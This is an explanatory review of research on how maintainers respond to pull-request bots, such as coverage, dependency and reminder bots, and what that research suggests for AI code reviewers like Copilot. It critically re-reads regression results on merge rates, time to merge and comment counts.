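# What studies of pull-request bots predict for AI code reviewers

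## Pull requests, review bots and AI reviewers

A pull request is a proposed set of changes to a software project's code. The contributor who submits it often lacks the authority to change the project directly, so other people discuss the proposal, ask for revisions, and accept or refuse it. Accepting it is called merging, and the people with authority to merge are the project's maintainers. Users of GitHub, the largest code-hosting site, merged 1.3 billion pull requests in the year to September 2026, according to company statistics summarized in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026).

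Since the mid-2010s many projects have also let bots take part in pull requests. Most of these bots follow fixed rules to report a number or to update a library when a new version comes out. AI reviewers, which use a large language model to read a pull request and write comments, became common only in 2025. Researchers have had about a decade to measure how people respond to rule-based bots and much less time with AI reviewers, so the older studies are a natural source of predictions. How well those predictions apply to AI reviewers depends partly on the stage of a pull request at which each tool acts.

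### One pull request from opening to merge

Suppose a contributor wants a small open-source web library to retry requests that a server rejects because it is receiving too many. She copies the code, writes a retry loop and a test for it, and opens a pull request with a short explanation. GitHub shows her changed lines beside the old ones, and the project's automated tests start.

Test coverage is the share of the code that the tests execute. *Quality Gatekeepers* (Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2021) describes a coverage bot, Codecov, that comments on every new pull request right after all tests have passed. Its comment gives the percentage by which coverage rose or fell and lists the affected files. In this example, coverage falls slightly because the contributor tested a retry that succeeds but forgot to test one that fails.

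At about the same time, an AI reviewer comments on the loop itself. The loop could run forever if the server never specifies how long to wait, so the reviewer suggests limiting the number of retries. This real example comes from GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, an account of its own AI reviewer, Copilot code review.

A dependency bot monitors the outside libraries that the project uses and opens its own pull requests when new versions appear, so it does nothing on this contributor's pull request. But it might have opened one yesterday to update the networking library that her code uses. That pull request goes through the same tests and waits for the same maintainer, and if it merges first, the contributor may have to adapt her work.

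Hours or days later, the maintainer skims the automated comments, reads the change, and asks whether the library should retry at all or leave that choice to its users. The contributor explains why it should retry, adds the limit and the missing test, and submits the new version. The tests run again, the AI reviewer may review the change again, and the maintainer approves and merges it.

A review can take several such rounds, with an AI reviewer, human reviewers or both. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) describes a workflow in which a human maintainer always makes the final decision. Many projects also require a set number of approvals before anyone can merge a pull request. Since September 2026, an approval from Copilot can count toward that number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option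 is off by default, and administrators can restrict it to particular files.

### What review is for

The maintainer's question was about design, not a defect, and by the end of the exchange two people understood the retry code instead of one. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) sorted review comments using Bacchelli and Bird's list of nine feedback types. Defect detection is one of the nine. Another is code improvement, which covers changes that make code clearer or better structured without fixing a bug. The list also includes asking why the author did something, pointing out consequences elsewhere in the system, requesting tests, explaining conventions or suggesting reading ("knowledge transfer"), and offering thanks or encouragement.

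Teaching matters especially in open source, where a newcomer may become a maintainer in a few years. Wessel and colleagues cite earlier research in which poor feedback on pull requests discouraged people from contributing again. A count of bugs caught would not measure how much contributors learn or whether they return.

AI reviewers comment on a narrower range of things than human reviewers do. Zhong and colleagues studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, each attached to a specific block of changed code. Over 95% of the AI reviewers' comments suggested code improvements or pointed out defects. Human reviewers did this too, but they also asked questions, discussed tests and passed on knowledge.

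### What the different bots do

Of the pull-request bots, those that comment are most like AI reviewers. Wessel and colleagues define code review bots as those that analyze code style, test coverage and code quality, and observe that they generally relay the output of an outside service. A useless comment can at most waste developers' attention, which is what they mean when they complain of noise.

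Bots that open pull requests create more work for people, because somebody has to decide what to do with each request. Xu and colleagues describe traditional bots of this kind as deterministic, meaning that a defined trigger produces a routine change that takes little understanding of the surrounding code. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write code, may now open pull requests too, and the content of theirs is far less predictable. In Xu and colleagues' data, 13 of 119 bot accounts were coding agents, and they accounted for only 1.7% of all pull requests.

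Reminder bots post a message when a pull request has been inactive for a set number of days, to prompt the author or a reviewer to return to it. Closing bots typically mark an inactive pull request as stale, post a warning, and close it if nobody replies. If the contributor was waiting for a maintainer the whole time, the bot closes the pull request because of the project's own delay.

A single account can do several of these jobs, so a study of "bots" in general may average over very different demands on people.

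### How AI reviewers differ from rule-based bots

A coverage bot computes one quantity, whereas an AI reviewer can comment on anything in the change, from a misleading variable name to a security hole, and recent versions draw on much more than the changed lines. Xu and colleagues caution that AI reviewers may still struggle with dependencies between modules and with unwritten design goals. Products are starting to address the dependency problem. Copilot can now read related public repositories during a review, according to GitHub's November release note, *Copilot code review* (2026).

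The other difference is how reliable the reports are, and it probably matters more for how people react. When a coverage bot reports a fall of half a percent, the figure is almost always right, even if nobody cares about it. An AI reviewer's finding (one issue that an automated tool reports) is a judgment that may be mistaken, so somebody has to check it before acting on it. A second run on the same code may also produce a different finding.

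According to the same release note, Copilot now looks for exposed passwords and access keys by both methods. It uses fixed patterns for more than 500 types of credential with a known format, which GitHub developed with the companies that issue them, and language models for secrets with no recognizable format. A string that matches a provider's exact format is very likely a real key, while one that a model flags because it looks like a password may be a placeholder in a test file. Both kinds of finding arrive as review comments, but a project might reasonably let only pattern matches block a merge. Deciding who sees a finding, and whether it can stop a merge, is called routing.

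A lack of comments is also harder to interpret from an AI reviewer than from a style checker. If a style checker posts nothing, the code broke none of its rules. GitHub reports that Copilot leaves no comment in 29% of its reviews, and in those cases a maintainer cannot tell whether the code is sound or the model overlooked something.

### What the outcome measures miss

Most studies of bots and AI reviewers rely on four measures, all of which researchers can compute from a project's public history.

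**Merge rate** is the share of pull requests that are merged. Some studies, such as Wessel and colleagues', instead report the monthly numbers of merged and unmerged pull requests. Neither measures quality, since a merged change can contain a bug that surfaces a year later, and rejecting a bad idea is one of the most useful things a reviewer can do. Both can also count accepted work as rejected, because maintainers sometimes copy a contributor's work into the project by hand and close the pull request.

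**Time to merge** runs from the opening of a pull request to its merging. Researchers usually take the median because a few pull requests stay open for months. The measure excludes pull requests that never merged, and a short time can mean either that the change was clear or that the maintainer barely looked at it. It also doesn't show where the time went. GitHub began to address this in September 2026 with *Usage metrics API adds pull request review stages* (2026), which splits the wait into time to first review, time from first to final review, and time from final review to merge, counting only human reviews. The clock starts when the author marks the work ready for review, whereas the figure for Copilot-reviewed pull requests in GitHub's *Copilot-reviewed pull request merge metrics now in the usage metrics API* (2026) starts at creation. A week spent as a draft therefore counts only in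 the Copilot figure.

**Human comments** are the comments that remain after researchers remove the bots' messages. A fall in their number could be good, if a bot has taken over tedious remarks about missing tests, or bad, if people have stopped talking about design. The count also mixes different kinds of comments. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) classified 11,118 human comments on pull requests from coding agents. About 28% were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a formatting error, and another 7% were commands to other automation. The remaining 65% included detailed criticism, but also "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me).

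**Addressed rate** is the share of review comments followed by a code change that deals with them. It comes closest to measuring whether comments were useful, but it takes the most work to measure. Zhong and colleagues counted a comment as addressed only if a later change dealt with it and survived into the merged code. Where the reviewer had proposed replacement code, they checked whether the new code resembled the proposal more than the original. For comments in plain language, they used a language model, whose judgments matched their own in all 50 cases they checked by hand. Under this definition, a correct warning on a pull request that nobody merges counts as unaddressed, even if the warning was the reason for the refusal. A pointless suggestion can also count as addressed, because a contributor may accept it just to get the pull request merged.

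GitHub's "resolved" label is a poor measure of whether a review comment led to a code change, because people can resolve a comment without changing any code. In August 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) introduced an option to record a reason for resolving a Copilot comment. Two weeks later, *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026) announced that Copilot would resolve its own comments when a new commit addresses them, so Copilot now produces part of the data on its own success.

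### How researchers mine repositories

GitHub stores a timestamp and an account name for each pull request, comment, review and merge in a public project. Repository mining means collecting these records in bulk and looking for patterns. Wessel and colleagues used GHTorrent, an archive of GitHub data, to find projects where any of four known review bots had commented. They kept 4,767 candidates that had been active for at least a year before and a year after the bot arrived, then totaled their activity by month.

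The method lets researchers study thousands of projects with little effort, and nobody behaves differently because a researcher is watching. But the projects chose when to install a bot. A project that adds a coverage bot may be improving the rest of its process in the same month, and its history will show the combined effect of the bot and the other changes.

Telling bots from people remains difficult. GitHub labels each account as a user or a bot, but the label does not show whether a bot uses AI. Zhong and colleagues had to check every bot account's website and documentation to identify 16 AI reviewers. Some automated accounts are also labeled as users. Duma and colleagues searched for account names that suggested a bot, inspected those accounts by hand, and removed more than a thousand comments that had been attributed to people. They also removed 1,044 pull requests from the set meant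 to be human-written. Some came from bot accounts. Others had descriptions that named a tool such as Copilot or Claude, and a check confirmed that an AI agent had created them. These filters would all miss an agent that works through a developer's own account and leaves no such trace.

The other standing problem is that people can review a change without leaving a record. If a maintainer studies a change for twenty minutes, finds nothing wrong and merges it, only the merge is recorded. Any discussion with the author in a chat channel is missing too. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues compared the two kinds of author, about 35% of the human-written pull requests had no recorded review of any kind, though someone may have read them.

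Even a recorded review may be weak evidence that someone read the code carefully. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source repositories for AI research and development. About 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI authorship had a formal review from someone other than the author. Yet only 20 to 26% of pull requests had comments on specific lines, excluding those from accounts that submit pull requests in bulk. Most reviews therefore included no line comments, and the data don't show whether those reviewers read carefully and had no objections or clicked "approve" out of habit.

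### How widely projects use AI reviewers

By March 2026 Copilot had carried out more than 60 million reviews. According to GitHub, it did more than one in five code reviews on the site, after tenfold growth since its launch in April 2025, and over 12,000 organizations ran it automatically on every pull request. Copilot has competitors, so the share for all AI reviewers must be higher. *The State of Coding AI on GitHub* (Tianzhou, 2026) counted reviews in a public archive of GitHub activity and found that AI tools produced over 60% of bot reviews in early 2026, up from roughly 20% at the start of 2025. CodeRabbit, an independent product, produced more reviews than Copilot in that count.

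These figures count all reviews posted, whether or not anyone used them. GitHub's reports to customers now distinguish developers who interact with the reviews from those whose pull requests only receive them (*Copilot usage metrics now identify active and passive Copilot code review users*, 2026).

Higher figures from research may not apply to projects in general, because the researchers chose projects that already used AI tools. AI reviewers started 55.7% of the conversations that Zhong and colleagues collected, but a project needed at least 100 AI-reviewed pull requests to enter the sample. Duma and colleagues found that 53% of the reviewed human-written pull requests in their comparison had reviews only from AI, but they studied repositories where coding agents were already at work.

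The figure the press cites most often is the share of GitHub pull requests started by coding agents. Rojas reports that this share was more than 40% in September 2026, up from 17% in March, and GitHub treats it as a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects. AI increasingly reviews these pull requests too. In August GitHub extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests from bots. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) counted 166,442 pull requests in which Copilot reviewed work by its own coding agent and 21,022 in which it reviewed work by another company's agent.

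## What changed when projects adopted rule-based review bots

The most detailed evidence on rule-based review bots comes from *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* (2020; OSS stands for open-source software), by Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues. They followed 1,194 GitHub projects for a year before and a year after the projects adopted a review bot, and later interviewed 12 practitioners to help explain the results. They concluded that projects with a bot merge more pull requests, reject fewer, and discuss them less. The first two conclusions match the coefficients in the paper's tables, but the third is doubtful. The tables also show a delay in merging, which the paper's conclusion omits.

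### A sample made up almost entirely of coverage bots

From the 4,767 candidate projects, the researchers removed those that had only tried out a bot and those without at least six months of steady pull request activity, which left 1,740. To isolate the effect of a single bot, they dropped 78 projects that used more than one of the bots under study and 196 that also used bots of other kinds. They also dropped 272 projects in which the bot had posted nothing for the last four months. The results therefore describe projects that kept their bot, not those that installed one, found it a nuisance and switched it off.

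Of the remaining 1,194 projects, 730 used Coveralls and 460 used Codecov. Both report test coverage, so the "code review bot" was a coverage bot in all but four projects. The results may not hold for bots that check style or look for security holes.

For each project and month, the researchers counted how many pull requests people merged and how many they closed without merging. For each of these two groups, they also took the monthly median of comments (excluding the bots' own), hours from opening to closing, and commits, which are the saved sets of changes that make up a pull request. They fitted a separate statistical model to each of the eight resulting outcomes. GitHub does not publish the date on which a project installed a bot, so they used the date of the bot's first comment and excluded the 30 days around it, when activity might be unstable.

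### The regression, term by term

If a project's merges were already rising, a simple before-and-after comparison would credit the bot with growth that was coming anyway. A regression discontinuity design tries to avoid this by fitting a trend to the months before adoption and then allowing the trend line to jump, to change slope, or both, when the bot arrives. Wessel and colleagues used this equation:

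*y* = α + β · time + γ · intervention + δ · time after intervention + η · controls + ε

Each observation is one project in one month, and *y* is the logarithm of the outcome, such as the number of merged pull requests. The constant α is the starting level. "Time" counts months from the start of the two-year period, so β is the slope before adoption. "Intervention" is 0 before adoption and 1 afterwards, so γ is the size of the jump at adoption. "Time after intervention" is 0 until adoption and then counts the months since, so δ is the change in slope, and the slope after adoption is β + δ. The controls, whose coefficients are η, include the project's age, its number of contributors and the number of pull requests opened that month. The error term ε is the variation left over. The researchers also gave each project and each programming language its own baseline, and they adjusted the significance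 tests for the large number they ran.

Since *y* is a logarithm, the coefficients describe proportional changes. The jump of 0.095 for merged pull requests is an increase of about 10% (*e*^0.095 ≈ 1.10).

In the fitted model, merges were growing by 0.4% a month before adoption (β = 0.004). A hypothetical project merging 50 pull requests a month just before it adopts a bot would therefore reach about 52 or 53 a month a year later without the bot. With the bot, merges rise to 55 a month at once. Growth then doubles to 0.8% a month (δ is also 0.004), and after a year the project merges between 60 and 61 a month. Merges are 10% higher with the bot than without it at adoption, and about 15% higher a year later.

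Some months have a count of zero, which has no logarithm, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers handled those months. The usual fix is to add one to every count. If they did that, the percentages are slightly inaccurate for projects that merge only a few requests a month.

### More merges and fewer rejections

These are the coefficients for all eight outcomes, with the conclusion Wessel and colleagues drew from each. A dash marks a coefficient that was not statistically significant.

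| Outcome | Monthly slope before | Jump at adoption | Monthly change in slope | Authors' conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged requests | +0.004 | +0.095 (10% more) | +0.004 | More |
| Unmerged requests | −0.004 | −0.163 (15% fewer) | −0.004 | Fewer |
| Comments, merged | – | +0.023 (2% more) | −0.002 | Fewer |
| Comments, unmerged | – | −0.025 (2% fewer) | – | No change over time |
| Time to merge | +0.027 | +0.256 (29% longer) | – | No change |
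| Time to close, unmerged | +0.012 | – | −0.028 | Shorter |
| Commits, merged | – | +0.137 (15% more) | – | No change |
| Commits, unmerged | −0.003 | – | – | No change |

For the first two outcomes, the jump and the change in slope are in the same direction. A year after adoption, merged requests are about 15% above their old trend in the model, and unmerged requests are about 19% below theirs. These estimates compare months with the same number of newly opened pull requests, so growth in submissions does not explain the differences.

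The effects are small compared with the usual differences between projects and from month to month. The number of newly opened requests explains far more of the variation in merges than bot adoption does. A maintainer watching a single project might not notice a 10% rise in merges.

The 12 interviewees, who included maintainers and contributors with experience of these bots, offered a plausible explanation. The bot's comment lets everyone see the state of a contribution, which makes maintainers more confident about merging it. Contributors also tend to fix what the bot reports without waiting for a maintainer to ask, so a pull request that might have stalled over a missing test is in better shape when a maintainer reviews it, and the discussion can turn to other things. The interviews followed the statistical analysis and were meant to explain its results, so they can't independently test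 them. It would also be hard to find and interview people who had given up on a project because of its bot.

### Comments rose before they fell

The claim that developers communicate less rests mainly on the number of comments on merged pull requests. The number rose by about 2.3% when the bot arrived, then fell by about 0.2% a month relative to the earlier trend. At those rates, the decline would cancel the initial rise after 11.5 months, but because both figures are rounded, the unrounded values could give anywhere from about 9 to 16 months.

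For most of the year that the data cover, and possibly all of it, people wrote slightly more comments on merged pull requests than they would have under the old trend, although the number was falling. Comments on unmerged requests dropped immediately, by about 2%. These changes are too small to notice in practice, since a typical pull request gets only a handful of comments.

In a review that shares the paper's title, Wilson (2021) suggested that comments fall because bots get pull requests merged faster, leaving less time to comment. The paper's tables don't support this, because time to merge rose at adoption and the model for comments already controls for how long requests stay open. But Wilson was right to caution that the researchers could not see email or chat, so some of the conversation may have moved there.

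### A delay that the conclusion leaves out

Time to merge jumped by about 29% (0.256 on a natural-log scale) when projects adopted the bot. A project with a median of 20 hours would go to about 26. The median was already rising by 2.7% a month before adoption, so the jump equals more than nine months of that growth. The monthly trend did not change significantly afterwards, so there was no sign of the delay fading.

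Nevertheless, Wessel and colleagues conclude that the time required for accepted requests "does not change" once a project has a bot. They do mention the increase in their discussion section, where they suggest that contributors need time to learn what the bot requires and that maintainers have more finished work waiting for them. If learning were the main cause, the delay should have shrunk as people got used to the bot. Instead, the estimated change in slope was slightly positive, though too uncertain to count as a further slowdown.

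The conclusions in the table use the change in slope as the measure of the bot's effect. Comments jumped and then declined, so the conclusion is "fewer". Time to merge and commits jumped and stayed up, so the conclusion is "no change". This measure works badly for a sudden, lasting change, which is what a new automated check is likely to cause.

It also makes the conclusion sensitive to small changes in the data. An earlier version of *Effects of Adopting Code Review Bots on Pull Requests to OSS Projects* covered 1,466 projects, including 272 whose bots were no longer active. In that version, time to merge jumped by 0.318 (37%) and then rose by a further 0.015 a month, and the paper concluded that merging takes more time. Without the 272 projects, the monthly rise fell to 0.009 and was no longer significant, and the conclusion changed from "more time" to "does not change". The initial jump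 changed proportionally less, from 37% to 29%.

The delay could come from a change in which pull requests get merged, rather than a longer wait for each one. If a maintainer would have refused a request but merges it because a bot's comment led the contributor to add tests, that request probably took longer than most. The same improvement could therefore explain both the increase in merged requests and the longer typical time to merge. Monthly medians can't distinguish this from a delay that affects every request.

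The pilot study, which the researchers used to form their hypotheses, also found a slowdown. It compared the year before and the year after two well-known projects, the Julia programming language and the web framework CakePHP, adopted Codecov. In both projects, the number of merged requests rose, the number of unmerged requests fell, and time to merge rose by a wide margin. In Julia, every monthly median after adoption was longer than every monthly median before it. But the pilot used simple before-and-after tests, which don't account for existing trends. The larger study found that time to merge was already rising steadily before projects adopted bots, and such a rise alone could produce the pattern seen in Julia.

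In the pilot, comments increased on both merged and unmerged pull requests in CakePHP but did not change significantly in Julia. The researchers therefore expected comments to rise in the main study, but they rejected that hypothesis. A pilot of two projects is too small to predict the effect across a thousand, and the average effect is also a poor guide to what will happen in any one project.

The same group had earlier studied a wider range of bots in *The power of bots* (2018). They sampled 351 popular projects, found bots in 93, and compared activity before and after adoption. Wessel and colleagues remark that the pilot, unlike this earlier work, found a significant difference in all four kinds of measure in at least one project. This may be because the earlier sample mixed bots with very different jobs, whose effects might cancel out.

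### How much of this the bots caused

Regression discontinuity earned its good reputation in cases where an arbitrary cutoff decides who receives something. If students who score 70 on an exam get a scholarship and students who score 69 do not, the two groups are nearly identical apart from the scholarship. But a maintainer chooses when a project installs a coverage bot, often for reasons connected with pull requests, so the date isn't arbitrary.

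Suppose a new maintainer takes over a neglected project, sets up the tests, and installs Codecov. Over the next two months, she works through a backlog of old pull requests and merges the good ones. The number of merges would rise. Time to merge would also rise, because these requests had been open for a long time and the researchers assigned each request to the month in which it closed. The regression would show both jumps when the project adopted the bot, even if nobody read the bot's comments.

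Automated testing is another likely confounder. A coverage bot is of little use unless the project runs its tests automatically on every change (continuous integration), and some projects probably introduced or overhauled continuous integration at about the same time as the bot. Earlier work by Vasilescu and colleagues found that projects that use continuous integration process more pull requests, so some of the increase in merges could come from the automated tests.

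The researchers studied only projects that adopted a bot, so they could not check whether similar projects without one changed over the same months. A single event across GitHub is unlikely to explain the jumps, because projects adopted bots at different times. A comparison group would have allowed the missing check, but it would not rule out an energetic new maintainer as the cause unless the researchers could find projects that also had one and did not install a bot.

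Another problem is that the model for time to merge controls for the number of comments and commits on each request, even though a coverage bot works partly by getting contributors to add commits. If the bot reports a gap and the contributor spends two days writing the missing test, the delay comes with an extra commit. The model compares only months with equal numbers of commits, so its estimate leaves out that part of the delay.

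The additional commits could add a large delay. In the model for time to merge, 1% more commits is associated with roughly 2.3% more time, and commits on merged requests rose by about 15% at adoption. If the additional commits took time in that proportion, the total delay would be about 76% instead of 29%. The 76% figure is only illustrative and probably too high, since difficult requests need both more commits and more time with or without a bot, but 29% is still not a safe estimate of the whole delay.

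Holding the number of opened requests constant also hides any effect the bot has on that number. If a bot's comments put off some newcomers, the project would receive fewer submissions, and the model would adjust for the drop as though the bot hadn't caused it. Newcomers' requests are probably among the most likely to fail, so losing them could even improve the measured outcome by leaving fewer rejections among those that remain. The study can't show whether a bot improves weak contributions or discourages the people who make them.

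### What happened when projects adopted GitHub Actions

The closest thing to a replication is a pair of studies by overlapping teams, who applied the same equation to GitHub Actions, GitHub's own automation system. It became available to everyone in November 2019. A project can set it to run a series of ready-made steps, also called Actions, whenever somebody opens or merges a pull request. The steps might run the tests, publish a release, or greet a first-time contributor.

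In *How Do Software Developers Use GitHub Actions to Automate Their Workflows?*, Kinsman, Wessel and colleagues (2021) studied 926 projects for six months before and after they adopted GitHub Actions. The number of rejected pull requests had been falling slightly before adoption and began to rise slightly afterward. They found no significant effect on the number of merged pull requests or on time to merge.

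*GitHub Actions* (2023), the follow-up by Wessel, Vargovich and colleagues, examined 662 projects from the 5,000 most popular repositories over the year before and the year after adoption. It reports fewer accepted pull requests, more rejected ones and a longer time to merge after adoption. Taken at face value, these results are nearly the reverse of those for coverage bots.

| Outcome (jump; monthly change in slope) | Coverage bots | Actions, 926 projects | Actions, 662 projects | Code-quality Actions only |
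|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged requests | +0.095; +0.004 | –; – | +0.036; −0.008 | –; – |
| Unmerged requests | −0.163; −0.004 | –; +0.008 | −0.041; −0.007 | –; −0.026 |
| Time to merge | +0.256; – | –; – | −0.124; +0.019 | –; – |

The coefficients show a less dramatic change than the summary does. In the 662 projects, rejections were growing by 1.2% a month before adoption. They dropped by 4% when the projects adopted Actions, then grew by only 0.5% a month. After about eight months, rejections exceeded their level just before adoption, but after a year they were still about 12% below the earlier trend. The paper's text describes a falling trend that reversed, which fits Kinsman and colleagues' results but not the newer table. Measured against the earlier trend, the larger and longer dataset links Actions to fewer rejections, as with coverage bots.

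The result for time to merge depends on whether one uses the jump at adoption or the slope afterwards. When projects adopted Actions, time to merge fell by 12%, then climbed by 1.9% a month, passed its old trend after six or seven months and ended the year about 11% above it. Averaged over the year, the fall and the climb almost exactly cancel. Wessel, Vargovich and colleagues conclude that merging takes longer because they also use the slope. Judged by the jump, coverage bots slow merging and Actions speed it up, but judged by the slope, coverage bots make no difference and Actions slow it down.

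Chen and colleagues, as cited by Wessel, Vargovich and colleagues, found instead that pull requests tend to stay open for less time after projects adopt Actions.

### Why the signs differ

Timing may account for some of the disagreement. The data from Wessel, Vargovich and colleagues end about two years after GitHub Actions launched, and each project needed a full year of data after adoption, so most of the 662 projects must have adopted Actions within roughly a year of the launch. Anything else that changed open-source work in 2020, including the pandemic, would fall close to the adoption date for many projects and would appear in the regression as an effect of Actions.

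The two lines of research may also count comments differently. The coverage-bot study excluded comments by bots. The Actions studies define the measure only as the number of comments, and Actions can post comments too. In the 662 projects, comments on merged requests dipped at adoption and then began to rise. The researchers interpret the rise as more discussion among developers, but some of it could be automated messages.

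The type of tool that the projects adopted probably matters most. A coverage bot adds a new comment to each pull request and often a new requirement for the contributor to meet, while GitHub Actions can be used for almost anything. Projects in the newer study used a median of four Actions, and the most common one, present in 97% of the adopting repositories, only copies the project's code to the machine where the other steps run. Many projects were also replacing automation they already had. Of the 209 discussions about Actions that Kinsman and colleagues read, 32 were about switching from another testing service, and a contributor to one of those projects might not have noticed any difference.

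Wessel, Vargovich and colleagues tested this idea by repeating the analysis for four categories of Action. The code quality category is closest to what Coveralls and Codecov do, since its Actions check style, coverage and similar properties and report back to developers. In that category, the number of rejected requests grew by 1.6% a month before adoption and shrank by about 1% a month afterwards. The researchers suggest that the feedback helps contributors improve requests that would otherwise be rejected. Practitioners in the coverage-bot study gave the same explanation for their results.

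This finding would be weak evidence alone, because it is one significant result from 32 models and a project that used several kinds of Action counted in more than one category. It gains some weight from agreeing with a separate study of different projects. The code-quality category showed no detectable change in time to merge, so it remains unclear whether the 29% delay came from coverage bots or from something else those projects were doing when they installed them.

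## How people treat bots that open, chase or close pull requests

When a bot opens a pull request, maintainers often respond slowly or not at all. *Bots Don't Mind Waiting, Do They?* (Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues, 2021) compared 6.9 million pull requests from bots with 13.8 million from people, all opened on GitHub between January 2019 and May 2020. The merge rate was 37% for bots and 73% for people.

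There are three plausible explanations. Maintainers may give a bot's requests low priority because nobody is pressing for an answer. They may distrust the bot, or they may be reacting to the kind of change, since bots mostly propose routine updates that can wait.

### Bots and people in 20 million pull requests

When a person merged a pull request, it had typically waited 10 hours if a bot opened it and 14 minutes if a human did. The first human response took about 12 hours for bots' requests and 13 minutes for people's. Only 2% of the bots' requests received any human comment, compared with 23% of people's. The bots' changes were much smaller on average, so size doesn't explain the delay. The paper calls the waiting times averages, but they are probably closer to medians. It also reports that people waited up to 33 hours for a first response, after excluding outliers, and a mean of 13 minutes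 would be hard to reconcile with waits that long.

The researchers suspected neglect because, in an earlier study, they had given a student team a bot that tidied up code. The students found it useful, but some of its pull requests stayed open for a week or more. Few students felt responsible for the bot, and it could not pester anyone for a review as a human author would.

The larger comparison is consistent with neglect but doesn't establish it. Most of the bots' requests updated dependencies, while people's requests could contain any kind of change. Four bot accounts opened more than 80% of the bots' requests, so the results largely describe a few products. One of those products, Dependabot, closes its own request when a newer version makes it obsolete, which lowers the merge rate without any maintainer refusing the request. The 14-minute wait also suggests that many people merged their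 own work without waiting for a reviewer.

### Greenkeeper and Dependabot

Greenkeeper was an early dependency bot for JavaScript projects. *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) compared 2,578 projects that used it with 3,619 that displayed a badge showing whether their dependencies were current, and 1,273 that did neither. Greenkeeper projects upgraded 1.6 times as often as those with neither tool, and badge projects 1.4 times as often. The projects chose their own tools, and those with neither were less popular, so some of the difference may be because the projects with a tool were more actively maintained.

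Maintainers merged only about a third of Greenkeeper's pull requests. Failed tests explain part of this. Among requests that triggered automated tests, 24% failed and maintainers merged 32%, so they merged at most 42% of those that passed. Some of the rest were redundant. Library authors sometimes release several versions within minutes, and Greenkeeper opened a request for each one, although a project needed only the last.

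Maintainers also had reason to doubt a passing test. Projects that used Greenkeeper reversed 35% more upgrades than projects with neither tool, usually after two or three days, which suggests that the new version had broken something the tests missed. But they also made about 58% more upgrades, so each upgrade was apparently no more likely to be reversed.

Greenkeeper also opened issues to warn that a project's tests had failed with a new dependency version within the range the project accepted. *There's no Such Thing as a Free Lunch* (Rombaut, Cogo and colleagues, 2023) studied the extra work these issues caused. According to a summary in *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (He, He and colleagues, 2022), the amount of extra work was large, and many of the warnings were false alarms caused by problems in the project's own test setup.

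A study by He and colleagues examined Dependabot, GitHub's own dependency bot, in 1,823 projects. Maintainers merged 70% of its half a million regular updates, with a median wait of four hours. The sample included only projects that had merged at least ten of Dependabot's requests, which excludes those that installed the bot and ignored it. The apparent big improvement on Greenkeeper may partly reflect this selection.

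The researchers measured how far dependencies lagged behind their latest versions in 613 projects. The average lag was 49 days when a project adopted Dependabot and 25 days three months later. It had fallen by about the same amount in the three months before adoption. Using a regression discontinuity model, the researchers still estimated a drop of 31 days at adoption, but some of these projects were clearly cleaning up their dependencies already.

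Many maintainers later tried to reduce the number of requests from Dependabot. Projects can cap how many of its requests are open at once, and 62.5% of the changes they made to this cap after the first 90 days lowered it. Dependabot was dropped by 206 projects (11%). Only 27 gave a reason; nine complained of too many notifications, and seven wanted to group related updates into one request. About two-thirds of the 206 switched to another bot or built their own automation. Dependabot now has a "cooldown" option that delays and batches updates, which should mean fewer requests for maintainers to sort through, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (2026).

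Erlenhov et al. (2022), in *Dependency management bots in open-source systems*, examined why projects adopt and abandon these bots. Of the 93 projects they studied, 77% had tried at least two of the five bots in the study. In the discussions they read, developers mainly hoped the bots would improve their software by bringing in security and bug fixes earlier. Noise was the most common theme when projects discussed dropping a bot, though only 11 of the 181 coded excerpts concerned dropping one.

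Merge rates in these projects ranged from 17% for a bot called Depfu to 76% for one called Renovate, although both do nearly the same job. Erlenhov et al. also found no clear difference between bots and people in how long pull requests stayed open, which they note conflicts with Wyrich and colleagues. The two findings may be compatible, because Erlenhov et al. excluded pull requests closed within a day, where most of the gap found by Wyrich and colleagues lies, and all the human pull requests in their own sample involved a dependency bot in some way.

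### Advice that nobody asked for

Projects choose to install Dependabot, but *Sorry to Bother You* (Brown and Parnin, 2019) tested a bot that projects had not asked for. The bot, tool-recommender-bot, sent pull requests to 52 Java projects to add Error Prone, a free tool that checks Java code for common mistakes. Every request had the same generic message and example, and a maintainer only had to merge it to start using the tool.

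After a week, maintainers had merged two requests, closed ten and left 40 unanswered. Of the two projects that accepted, one later removed the tool because it caused problems with the build, the process that turns source code into a working program. Eight comments were complaints about broken builds, often because Error Prone had found real errors in the project's code and stopped the build. Five were complaints that the bot had disturbed the formatting of a configuration file.

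Most of these requests failed because nobody responded, so the complaints explain only a minority of the failures. A week is also a short time for a volunteer project to respond, and the study had no comparison group of people making the same suggestion. The bot's label can't be the main reason for the failures, because GitHub flagged the original bot account within hours and the researchers switched to one that looked human. Still, at least one maintainer realized that an automated tool had made the change.

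### Reminders in two randomized trials

The strongest evidence on pull-request bots comes from reminder bots, because two companies assigned reminders at random. Microsoft's bot, Nudge, predicts how long a pull request should take and posts a reminder when it takes longer. A fuller version also waits until there has been no activity for at least 24 hours, then works out whether the author or a reviewer is causing the delay and tags that person.

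In *Nudge*, Maddila, Upadrasta and colleagues (2020) randomly divided 12,356 overdue pull requests from 147 repositories into three groups. Requests without a reminder stayed open for 197 hours on average, those with a basic reminder for 113 hours (43% less), and those with a fuller reminder for 78 hours (61% less).

Developers' reactions differed even more. Of those who rated the basic reminder, 47% rated it positively, compared with 78% for the fuller version. The basic version annoyed authors who were waiting for a reviewer and people who had worked on the request the day before. Choosing the right person and the right moment seems to have mattered more to developers than the predicted duration, which was off by 33 hours on average, compared with 36 for guessing the average duration every time.

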